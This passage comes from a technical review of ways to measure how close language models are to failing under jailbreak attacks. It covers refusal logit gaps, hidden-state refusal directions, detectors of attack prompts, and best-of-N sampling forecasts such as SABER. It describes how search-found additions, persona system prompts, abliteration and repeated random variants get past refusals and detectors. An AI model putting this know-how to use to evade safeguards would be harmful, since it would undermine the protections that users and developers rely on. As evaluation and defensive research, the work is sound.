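| Spaces treated uniformly | 0.9 (86%) | 5.2 (96%) | 2.1 (91%) |

Adding synonyms changed nothing because the highest-scoring words were already on the lists. Shortening the lists and making the spaces uniform each changed how the models ranked by gap. Gemma has the largest gap with the original lists, Qwen with the short lists and Llama with uniform spaces. With the short lists, Llama appears more likely to comply than refuse on almost half of the requests, although its replies nearly always open with a refusal.

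Qwen's figure of 4.4 is also well above its median of 1.5 on the full 520 requests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If Qwen's gap were 4.4, Llama's would be about three times as large instead of eight times.

Li and Liu conclude that the gap should be used within one model, and that anyone reporting it should list the exact tokens. They warn against comparing its size between models with different tokenizers. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by e in any model, but the odds concern particular words, and each model has its own habitual ways of opening a refusal or an answer.

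Even within a model, the lists affect which requests seem closest to failing. The rank correlation between the original gaps and those from the short lists was 0.85 for Qwen, 0.82 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma, where 1 means an identical ranking. With uniform spaces, it was 0.64, 0.73 and 0.48. So two testers who choose different lists could disagree considerably about which of a model's refusals are weakest.

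### Closing the gap and getting an answer

A measure of margin should also predict failures. On the three small models, Li and Liu compared four kinds of addition: those found by their own search, those found by an older search method, random text and a stock phrase. The kinds that left the smallest median gap also succeeded most often. Li and Liu describe this as mainly an internal consistency check, because their search picks additions that close the gap. Stronger evidence is that the pattern also held for the random text and the stock phrase, which nobody had optimized to close it.

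This evidence is still rather indirect. The comparison shows that additions that shrink the gap more tend to work more often, but not that the requests with the smallest initial gaps fail first, which someone using the gap as a safety margin would want to know.

Li and Liu also used their search to check whether a safety fix generalizes. They trained two Qwen models to refuse requests that came with four of the eight additions, then tested the models on the other four. In the 0.5B model, the success rate of the four additions left out of training fell from 83% to 63.8%, and a new search on the retrained model found additions that succeeded 56.2% of the time. In the 7B model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 1.5%, and a new search found none that worked. The 7B model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 1.7%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The test used a single training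 setup and a limited search, and a stronger attacker might still succeed.

### After the first word

The first token is a good place to measure the gap because safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that this training changes a model's token probabilities mostly over the first few tokens, and that the trained model behaves much more like its base version after that. A model with a wide gap at the first token may therefore still comply if an attack gets the reply past its first few words.

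A reply can also begin by agreeing and then turn into a refusal. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) try to capture such changes with a method called Temporal Logit Observability. It computes a margin before the first token and again at every step of the reply, for about 64 tokens in the main experiment.

Their margin has the opposite sign to Li and Liu's gap, so a positive value means compliance scores higher than refusal. They also use longer lists (26 refusal entries and 21 compliance entries) and average the ten highest-scoring tokens from each, instead of using only the top one. This makes the margin less sensitive to any single token.

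The experiment covered four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of jailbreak: a manipulative conversation over several turns, a short piece of text found by search and added to the request, and a fictional framing. Each of the 12 combinations of model and attack used 60 harmful requests, giving 720 replies. Overall, 39.6% of the attacks succeeded.

The margin often changed direction. In 40.0% of the failed attacks, it favored compliance before the first token but favored refusal on average over the reply, compared with only 7.7% of the successful ones. In one example, Mistral received the same harmful question in two attacks. The margin first favored refusal at the fifth token in the attack that failed, but only at the 42nd in the one that succeeded.

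Park and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well the margin separates successful from failed attacks. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Measure | All 720 replies together | Average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
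| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin over the reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| How late refusal first takes the lead | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Refusal phrases in the reply | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The second column gives the fairer comparison because it averages the results within each combination of model and attack. The average margin over the reply does best there, at 0.750 compared with 0.705 for the margin before the first token. The gain is modest, and some combinations had as few as three successful attacks. In the first column, following the reply helps a lot, and the best measure is how late refusal takes the lead, which comes last in the second column. But the first column mixes models and attacks with very different success rates, so a measure can do well in it just by telling the combinations apart.

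The results also vary greatly by model. The average margin over the reply has an AUC of 0.943 for Llama but only 0.551 for Qwen, which is little better than guessing.

### Putting models on one scale

Park and colleagues agree that raw margins are not comparable between models. In their data, the average margin before the first token favored compliance in all 12 combinations, including those where only 5% of attacks succeeded. For Mistral, the margin was 4.51 in the multi-turn attack, which succeeded 5% of the time, and 3.04 in the fictional framing, which succeeded 80% of the time. So a margin of zero does not mark the boundary between refusal and compliance, and a higher margin does not always mean more failures.

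Their solution is to place the successful attacks between two reference points from the same model and attack:

relative position = (average for successful attacks − average for all harmful requests) ÷ (average for harmless requests − average for all harmful requests)

The relative position of the successful attacks is where their average margin falls on a scale from 0, the average for all harmful requests, to 1, the average for harmless requests in the same format as the attack. For Llama with the fictional framing, the margin over the reply averaged −0.11 for all harmful requests and +0.72 for harmless ones. The successful attacks averaged about 0.59, which is 84% of the way from the harmful average to the harmless one, so their relative position is 0.84.

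Each combination gets two such numbers, one for the margin before the first token and one for the average over the reply. The fictional framing succeeded about equally often against Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but the first number was 0.35 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, and the second was 0.84 for Llama and 0.31 for Qwen. Park and colleagues conclude that attacks with the same success rate can work in different ways.

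However, the relative position gets closer to zero the more often an attack succeeds, because the average for all harmful requests includes the successful attacks. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is a fifth of the difference between successes and failures. Two combinations are therefore comparable only if their success rates are similar. The denominator can also be tiny. It was 0.06 for Mistral with the fictional framing before the first token, so a very small change in the margin would change the result a lot.

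In a statistical test, seven of the 12 combinations had a position reliably different from zero, but none of the three Qwen combinations did. The contrast between Llama and Qwen is therefore less certain than it appears from the two pairs of numbers. A more basic limitation is that researchers can compute a relative position only after some attacks have succeeded. It describes how a model failed, and is little help in estimating how close a model that has not yet failed is to failing.

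### Stopping a reply early

Park and colleagues also used the margin as a simple safeguard. If the refusal score does not exceed the compliance score at any of the first five tokens, the software stops the reply and replaces it with a refusal. This lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It reduced the success rate of the fictional framing on Mistral from 80% to zero, but had no effect on the multi-turn attack on any of the four models.

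The rule lets a reply continue only if the margin favors refusal at some point in the first five tokens. It never stopped a reply to a plain harmless question, which is odd, because the margin must then have favored refusal early in every one of those replies. A brief lead for the refusal words evidently doesn't mean that the model is about to refuse.

The rule stopped a much larger share of replies, 46.0%, when harmless requests were in the format of an attack. A second version, which also considers the margin before the first token, stopped only 12.6% of these replies but lowered the attack success rate by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

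### Scoring whole replies

Lists of words become unnecessary if one compares complete replies. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, do this for harmless requests that look dangerous:

margin = log-probability of a complete refusal − log-probability of a complete helpful answer

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Chen, Hao and colleagues use this margin in a proof about why models refuse harmless requests even when their training data contain the correct answers. A small training step on harmful examples changes the margin of a harmless request by approximately

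step size × (A + R)

A and R both compare the actual training step with two hypothetical steps, one that teaches the model to refuse the harmless request and one that teaches it to answer. A covers the few directions of change that dominate training on harmful examples, and R covers all other directions. Each term is positive if, in the directions it covers, the actual step is more like the refusal step. If A is larger than the absolute value of R, a small enough step moves the model toward refusing the harmless request.

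The experiments fit this account. Llama-2-7B answered 26.5% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of this kind. After ordinary training on a mixture that included correct answers to such requests, it answered 66.0%. When the researchers removed the directions typical of harmful examples from the updates for these requests, it answered 72.0%, and its score on a set of harmful requests barely changed (0.95 vs. 0.96). These results measure behavior, so they don't test the margin as a predictor.

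As a measure, a whole-reply margin has an obvious weakness, which is length. Every additional token lowers a reply's log-probability, and helpful answers are usually much longer than refusals. The usual remedy is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, but this creates a different problem. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | First token | Later tokens | Total | Average per token |
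|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 10 tokens | 0 | 9 × −0.3 | −2.7 | −0.27 |
| Answer, 200 tokens | −12.7 | 199 × −0.1 | −32.6 | −0.16 |

The margin from the totals is 29.9 in favor of refusal. Only 12.7 of this comes from the first token, and the rest comes from the answer being longer than the refusal. A 400-token answer would raise the margin to 49.9 without making the model any less likely to start answering.

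Dividing by length removes most of this effect, but the answer then scores 0.11 per token higher than the refusal. The model would almost never give that answer, because its first token has a probability of about three in a million. Averaging spreads the effect of that unlikely token over 200 tokens, most of which are easy to predict once the answer has begun. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, a per-token average hides the part of the reply where the refusal happens.

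Neither version solves the problem of which replies to compare. A model can refuse or answer a request in many ways, and the margin covers only one of each. The model could give the chosen answer a low probability and still comply often with different wording. How often it complies depends on the total probability of all complying replies, which has to be estimated by sampling.

### Scores that outsiders can't see

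All of these measures need the scores of particular tokens, which developers of closed models rarely provide in full. Some services return the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, for example the top 20. Li and Liu found that the affirmative token they needed would appear in such a list for 8% of requests with Qwen, 2% with Gemma and none with Llama. The token is less likely to appear when the gap is wider, so the safest refusals are the hardest to measure.

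Tracking the margin through the reply doesn't help. Park and colleagues recomputed it for Llama using only the top 20 tokens at each step. Those included just 2–3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5–2.6% of the compliance tokens, and the recomputed margin had almost no correlation with the true margin (between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the attack). With the top 200 tokens, the correlation was still only 0.04–0.47.

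An outsider can try additions found on open models, but this measures only their success rate, not the gap. On Claude Haiku 4.5, Li and Liu's additions succeeded 5.4% of the time and a stock phrase 4.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The low success rate could mean that the model's gap is large, or only that additions made for other models work poorly on it.

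## Distance to the refusal boundary inside the model

A model computes its logits from its hidden states, so the difference between requests it refuses and requests it answers should be visible inside the network before the reply begins. Researchers who can run an open model can record the hidden state for any prompt in one forward pass. If refused prompts lie in one region and accepted prompts in another, a prompt's distance from the boundary between them could serve as the safety margin. This distance depends on how later layers represent the whole prompt, unlike embedding distance, which concerns the tokens as they enter the network.

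### From two averages to a signed distance

The usual method starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. Researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, average each set and subtract:

refusal direction = average hidden state of harmful prompts − average hidden state of harmless prompts

Dividing the result by its length gives a direction r of length 1. A prompt with hidden state h gets the score h · r, its position along that direction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* computes the direction and score this way but calls r a harmfulness direction, because the two sets differ in harmfulness and not in whether the model refused them.

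Subtracting a threshold t from the score gives a signed distance, h · r − t. Points with a score of exactly t form a plane at right angles to r. The distance is positive on the harmful side of this plane and negative on the harmless side.

Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose the harmful prompts average (6, 3) and the harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 and the harmless average scores 1.6. A threshold halfway between them is 4.1. A new prompt at (5, 1) scores 4.6, so its signed distance is +0.5. This puts it on the harmful side, but only a fifth as far from the plane as the average harmful prompt, which is at +2.5.

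The halfway point is a convention, and the model may not start refusing there. The unit is arbitrary too. If another model represented the same prompts with numbers ten times as large, the new prompt's distance would be +5 even if the two models behaved identically. Some researchers therefore use cosine similarity, which divides the score by the length of h and lies between −1 and 1. This removes the difference in overall size, but at a cosine of 0.2, one model can still refuse often and another rarely.

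### One direction or several

Much of the interest in this direction comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that removing a single direction from a model's hidden states suppressed refusals of harmful prompts, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the result covered 13 chat models. If refusal depended on one direction alone, distance along it would be close to an ideal margin.

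Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, cite later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found refusal has a multidimensional structure, which its title describes in terms of "concept cones". A cone is a set of directions that also contains every positively weighted mixture of them. A prompt could move back along one of these directions and still be refused because of another, so distance along a single direction might understate its margin. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, so a difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests may mix the two.

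The refusal–affirmation gap is closely related to these distances. A typical model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the final hidden state h and a list of numbers w that belongs to the token. For one refusal token and one affirmative token, this means that

gap = h · w(refusal) − h · w(affirmative) = h · (w(refusal) − w(affirmative))

The gap is therefore also a position along a direction, but at the end of the network and for two particular words. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction in earlier layers, so the two measurements could in principle change independently. Li and Liu found that closing the gap moves the hidden state off the refusal direction. A wide gap and a large distance from the refusal boundary are thus not independent evidence that a refusal is secure.

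### One attack in six contexts

A good measure of the margin should help explain why the same model resists an attack in one setting and fails in another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

The researchers prepared attack texts for 50 AdvBench requests, using three kinds of attack on seven open models in their default setting. They then sent the same texts with five other system prompts, each giving the model a personality: open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic. They set the temperature to 0. Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded in any of the six settings.

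These are the attack success rates, in percent, for an attack that makes use of the model's token probabilities:

| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
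| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default. Others lowered it. With a different attack, the agreeable personality reduced the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. The conscientious one raised the rate for Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points in the table but did not change it under another attack.

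Some of the system prompts that Park, Kim and colleagues describe as irrelevant to safety are somewhat related to it. The agreeable one tells the model to be a moral compass, and the conscientious one tells it to consider the consequences of its actions. But ordinary job descriptions also had large effects. With 15 role prompts that users had shared online, the success rate for Llama-2-13B ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor.

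The most striking result, the jump from 2% to 58%, depends on the test. The rate rose similarly on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other sets of harmful requests, scored by a judge that looks for refusal phrases, the same attack on Llama-2-7B never succeeded in any of the six settings. The default rate of 2% also depends partly on the temperature, and rose to 20% at temperature 1.

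Park, Kim and colleagues propose reporting a stability score alongside the ASR. The score is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates (as fractions) across the settings. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar default success rates in the table, but their stability scores are 0.881 and 0.621. A high score does not by itself mean that a model is safe. Vicuna has the highest score of the seven models, 0.977, because the attack nearly always works on it.

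### What position predicts

To see whether these differences also appear inside the model, Park, Kim and colleagues recorded the hidden state of Llama-2-13B at the end of each of 300 attack prompts (50 requests in six settings). They then used logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, to find the axis that best distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, rather than using the difference between harmful and harmless averages.

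Position on this axis predicted the outcome very well, with an AUC between 0.971 and 0.976 on held-out examples, depending on the layer. Across settings, the average position of the prompts also had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rate.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an axis that separates successes from failures almost perfectly will also place settings with more successes further along it, and there were only six settings. The AUC may also be inflated. The same requests and system prompts recurred throughout the data, so the axis could partly reflect which of them were easy to break.

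In a harder test, the researchers fitted the axis on the personalities and tested it on a different kind of system prompt, the 15 shared role prompts. The AUC fell to 0.890 and the correlation to 0.61, which is still far better than chance. The researchers suggest that the axis may partly capture features of the kind of system prompt it was fitted on. The requests, the model and the attack were the same as before, so the result doesn't show that the axis would predict the success of a different attack.

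They do not claim that position on the axis causes the outcome. They recorded the hidden states but did not change them, and a system prompt could affect the position and separately affect the reply. To establish causation, an experiment would have to move the hidden state along the axis while keeping the prompt fixed.

### Recognized as harmful, answered anyway

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports such an experiment on the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. The researchers extended an existing set of harmful and harmless prompts from 14 languages to 23 and computed the direction from the ten languages most common on the web. When they removed this direction at a middle layer, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost none of the harmful prompts in those ten languages, and Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each refused fewer than 15%. The direction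 therefore affects refusal, at least in these models.

However, the same position did not lead to the same behavior in every language. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten common languages but only 43.9% in six much rarer ones, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in the rarer languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85. But harmful prompts scored lower there, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

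In the two-dimensional example, this is like moving the average harmful prompt from +2.5 to +0.5 and the average harmless one from −2.5 to −4.5. The two groups are as far apart as before, but many more harmful prompts now fall on the wrong side of the plane. A threshold that works in English can therefore fail in Amharic in the same model.

The researchers tried to correct this with a classifier that uses ten directions instead of one. They set its threshold for each rare language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. During generation, the software adds the original direction to the hidden state if the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes that direction otherwise. Refusals of harmful prompts in the rare languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

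The harmful prompts that the intervention did not fix had smaller margins than those it fixed, and the harmless prompts that it wrongly turned into refusals had smaller margins than those the models still answered. These are the average distances from the classifier's threshold, regardless of side, and they are comparable only within a column:

| Prompts | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
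| Harmful, newly refused | 0.460 | 0.551 | 0.394 |
| Harmful, still answered | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.319 |
| Harmless, newly refused | 0.342 | 0.353 | 0.419 |
| Harmless, still answered | 0.526 | 1.120 | 0.703 |

The classifier had mislabeled 93.7% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. A good classifier's mistakes tend to be close calls, so Gemma's pattern is roughly what one would expect. In 67.8% of Qwen's remaining failures, however, the classifier correctly labeled the prompt harmful and the software added the direction, but the model answered anyway. In Amharic, this happened with 52.1% of all harmful prompts. The line between harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not the same as the refusal boundary.

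### Near the plane but far from everything else

Distance along one direction also ignores movement at right angles to it. In the two-dimensional example, the prompts at (−1, 9) and (5, 1) both score 4.6 and have a signed distance of +0.5. Yet they are 10 units apart, and the prompt at (−1, 9) is far from both of the original groups.

Mahalanobis distance can detect such outliers because it measures how far a point is from a group's average relative to the group's spread in each direction. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 2 along the refusal direction and 1 across it. The prompt at (5, 1) is one standard deviation from the harmful average along the direction and one across it, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. Its distance from the harmless average is about 1.8. The prompt at (−1, 9) is nine standard deviations from both averages across the direction,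 so its distance from each is about 9.1.

Real attacks can produce outliers of this kind. Derya and Sunar found that prompts tailored to get past JBShield, a detector that uses hidden states, lie in a region apart from both ordinary harmful prompts and harmless ones. They then built a detector that describes each prompt by 15 numbers, based on its cosine similarity to the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, and flags prompts with a large Mahalanobis distance. Its AUC against these attacks was 0.99, and the best attack they designed against it succeeded 7% of the time.

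A prompt may have a small signed distance because it is an ordinary borderline request, or because it is unlike anything the researchers used to place the plane. In the second case, the distance is a poor predictor of what the model will do.

### Scoring a model from its hidden states

All these distances belong to individual prompts. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, try to rate a whole model by how differently it represents attacks and ordinary conversations. The method works as follows:

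1. Run the model on harmless conversations, jailbreak attempts, plain harmful requests, and jailbreak attempts in which a stock refusal replaces the model's replies.
2. Record the hidden state just before each reply, and find the few directions in which the harmless conversations vary most. These define a flat surface that represents normal behavior.
3. At each step of a conversation, measure the angle between the direction in which the hidden state is moving and the direction that leads straight away from this surface.
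4. Compare the angles from two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they overlap less.

The final score is the average of two ratios. The first is the separation between jailbreaks and harmless conversations divided by the separation between plain harmful requests and harmless conversations. The second is the smallest separation between jailbreaks and their refused versions during the conversation divided by the largest. Higher scores are supposed to mean safer models.

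Lin and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 21 red-teaming tests, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. The tests included more than 7,000 cases. Lin and colleagues report that the two rankings of models agree strongly, though somewhat less as they include more models, and that their method needs less than 1% of the tokens and running time of red-teaming. They did not set aside any model families for a final test.

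In Lin and colleagues' results table, which covers 36 models, the rank correlation between the average of the two ratios and the overall safety score is only about 0.1. Llama-3-8B, for example, has one of the highest safety scores, 80.0 out of 100, but one of the lowest average ratios, 0.16. The strong agreement therefore probably depends on which models one compares. The rankings also vary with the choice of conversations. When Lin and colleagues switched between four sets of jailbreak conversations, the rankings had an average rank correlation of about 0.72.

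They also suggest that the separation between conversations could warn developers of a problem during training. In one set of training runs meant to make a model safer, changes in the separation came before changes in the refusal rate in 74% of cases, by a median of 4.4 training steps. But the changes in separation came before changes in the rate of unsafe replies in only 45% of cases and after them in 48%, so the separation is less useful as an early warning of actual harm.

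### Comparing a model with its official release

Huang and colleagues take on the narrower task of detecting whether a modified model has lost some of the original's safety. Their procedure, SafeVec, produces a Refusal Alignment Score (RAS) from 0 to 100. SafeVec first computes refusal directions from the model's official release, using 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. For each modified version, it then averages the cosine similarity between the version's hidden states and these directions, giving plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts half the weight each. This average is called the alignment.

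The score depends on how far the alignment has dropped from that of the official release:

RAS = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(5(d − 0.75)))

In this formula, d is the drop divided by a typical drop for unsafe models in the same family, with a small correction for differences between families. Huang and colleagues set this scale using other modified versions with known attack success rates. RAS is 97.7 if the alignment hasn't dropped at all and 50 if d is 0.75.

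The table gives the formula's results for several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these versions were used to set the scale, so they are not an independent test. The attack success rates are for harmful requests without a jailbreak. "Abliterated" means someone has deliberately weakened the model's internal representation of refusal.

| Version | Alignment | RAS | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
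| Official release | 0.238 | 98 | 10.6% |
| Configurable | 0.106 | 89 | 12.7% |
| Official release, refusal directions partly removed | 0.002 | 67 | 44.8% |
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.004 | 68 | 93.9% |
| Uncensored | −0.103 | 35 | 63.3% |
| Abliterated | −0.168 | 19 | 93.3% |

The third and fourth versions have almost the same alignment, but one complies about twice as often as the other. When refusal directions were removed step by step from the official release, the attack success rate rose smoothly with every drop in alignment. The fine-tuned Lexi model doesn't fit that pattern. How someone weakened a model evidently matters, and a model may become unsafe in ways that this direction doesn't capture.

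RAS did well overall on models that were not used to set its scale. Huang and colleagues tested 18 of these models, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The correlation between RAS and the share of harmful requests not answered was 0.934, and the rank correlation was 0.851. In pairwise comparisons, RAS ranked the safer model higher 83% of the time. The results were weaker for Gemma, with a rank correlation of 0.771 and a confidence interval that reached down to zero.

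The mix of models probably made the task easier. At least six of the 18 have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and a score based on the refusal direction should easily distinguish a model without much of that direction from an ordinary one. Smaller differences, such as those between two carefully trained models, are harder to detect. One Gemma version used to set the scale had a lower alignment than the official release but complied with fewer requests (7.6% compared with 23.0%).

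The test also measured compliance with plain requests, even though jailbreak prompts contribute to the score. Huang and colleagues have therefore shown that RAS tracks how often related models refuse, but they have not shown that it tracks how hard those refusals are to break, which is what matters for a safety margin.

None of the 18 models came from a new family. Applying the method to a new family requires an official release with compatible hidden states and several modified versions with known attack success rates. The method also cannot compare official releases with each other, because each scores 97.7 by definition. The official Llama and Qwen models therefore have the same score, although Llama complied with 10.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen with 23.6%.

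## How success grows with the number of attempts

Measuring hidden states requires access to the inside of a model, but anyone can send the same request repeatedly, even to a closed model, and count the attempts until one succeeds. This count is easy to understand, but rare successes take many attempts to find. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that predict the outcome of many attempts from the results of far fewer.

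### Ten thousand versions of a request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) sent models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, each up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the text. A judge model checked the replies, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The tested models are now old, but later work still uses the method and the data.

A single attempt with the unaltered text succeeded on 0.6% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With altered versions of the text, the success rate rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, it was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

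Within 500 attempts, altered requests had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of unaltered requests that were simply resampled, depending on the model. Yet an altered version that had worked once often failed when the researchers sent it again, so success was partly luck. At temperature 1, such versions worked on 46% of repeats with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Success rates rose with the number of attempts N in a fairly regular way, which Hughes and colleagues describe with a power law:

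−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR@N is a fraction between 0 and 1, the logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is roughly the share of requests that no attempt has broken. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates of 41% and 78% imply that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −log(ASR@N), so ASR@N is about 62% at 1,000 attempts.

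To test the rule, they fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. For text requests, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, which made the most vulnerable models look safer than they were.

### Why the average slows down

A power law is surprising because, if every attempt at a request had the same independent chance of success p, the chance that all attempts fail would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. With p = 1%, that chance would be 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. A power law with b = 0.28 falls far more slowly.

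Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference. Using the data from Hughes and colleagues, they confirmed that the failure rate for each individual request does fall exponentially. The slow decline appears only in the average, because some requests are much harder to break than others. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

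1. After N attempts, nearly all requests with a p well above 1/N have fallen, and nearly all those with a p well below 1/N are intact. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with a p below 1/N.
2. Ten times as many attempts lower this cutoff by a factor of ten.
3. Suppose that every tenfold reduction in the cutoff leaves half as many requests below it. Then every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

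Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A small b means that many requests have a tiny chance of success, which makes the average change slowly as the number of attempts grows.

They also explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception and fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

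The exponent therefore depends on the choice of requests as well as the model. A tester who removed the hardest requests would get a steeper curve for the same model.

### Same first attempt, different hundredth

The main method for predicting ASR@N is SABER, from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

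p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average of p is α/(α + β), and this is the success rate on a single attempt. Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so by the result above, α is also the exponent of the power law. A small α means slow growth. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.)

Two distributions with the same average show how much α matters. Beta(0.1, 0.9) and Beta(1, 9) both give a 10% success rate on the first attempt. The median request has a success probability of 7.4% under Beta(1, 9) but only about 0.1% under Beta(0.1, 0.9), where a minority of very easy requests bring the average up to 10%. The last column shows what would happen if every request had a success probability of exactly 10%.

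| Attempts | Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Beta(1, 9) | Exactly 10% for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 53% | 65% |
| 100 | 41% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

We can't distinguish these cases using the single-attempt rate or a formula that treats all requests as equally difficult. The formula would give the last column every time.

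### From 100 attempts to 1,000

To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. A standard statistical method then finds the α and β that make these counts most likely. This is better than treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a small chance of success.

For large N, the unbroken share is approximately a constant divided by N^α. Comparing its value at N with its value at n removes the constant:

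ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests are broken within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 0.5, so it drops from 40% to 20% and ASR@1,000 is 80%. If α were 1, the unbroken share would drop to 4% and ASR@1,000 would be 96%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They then drew 100 of the attempts per request, predicted ASR@1,000 from them and compared the prediction with the full data.

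SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method, which assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) The simpler method does badly because it predicts that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

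The average makes SABER look slightly better than it is, because several combinations ended close to 100%, where any sensible forecast would do well. The largest error was about 6 points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations so, like the earlier forecasts, they tend to make models look slightly safer than they are.

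The method also needs enough requests. When the researchers cut the number from 159 to 40, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely with ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Testers with a limited budget may therefore do better to add requests than to repeat the same ones hundreds of times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) covers how to allocate attempts for any task with a yes-or-no outcome, including those where success is desirable.

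### When a Beta distribution doesn't fit

Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical check of the Beta assumption. The others had borderline results or too many requests with a success probability near 0 or 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the Beta distribution fit worse for models with a defense in which the model first assesses the request. Some requests succeeded on almost every attempt and many others only rarely, a pattern with two peaks that a single Beta distribution could not reproduce.

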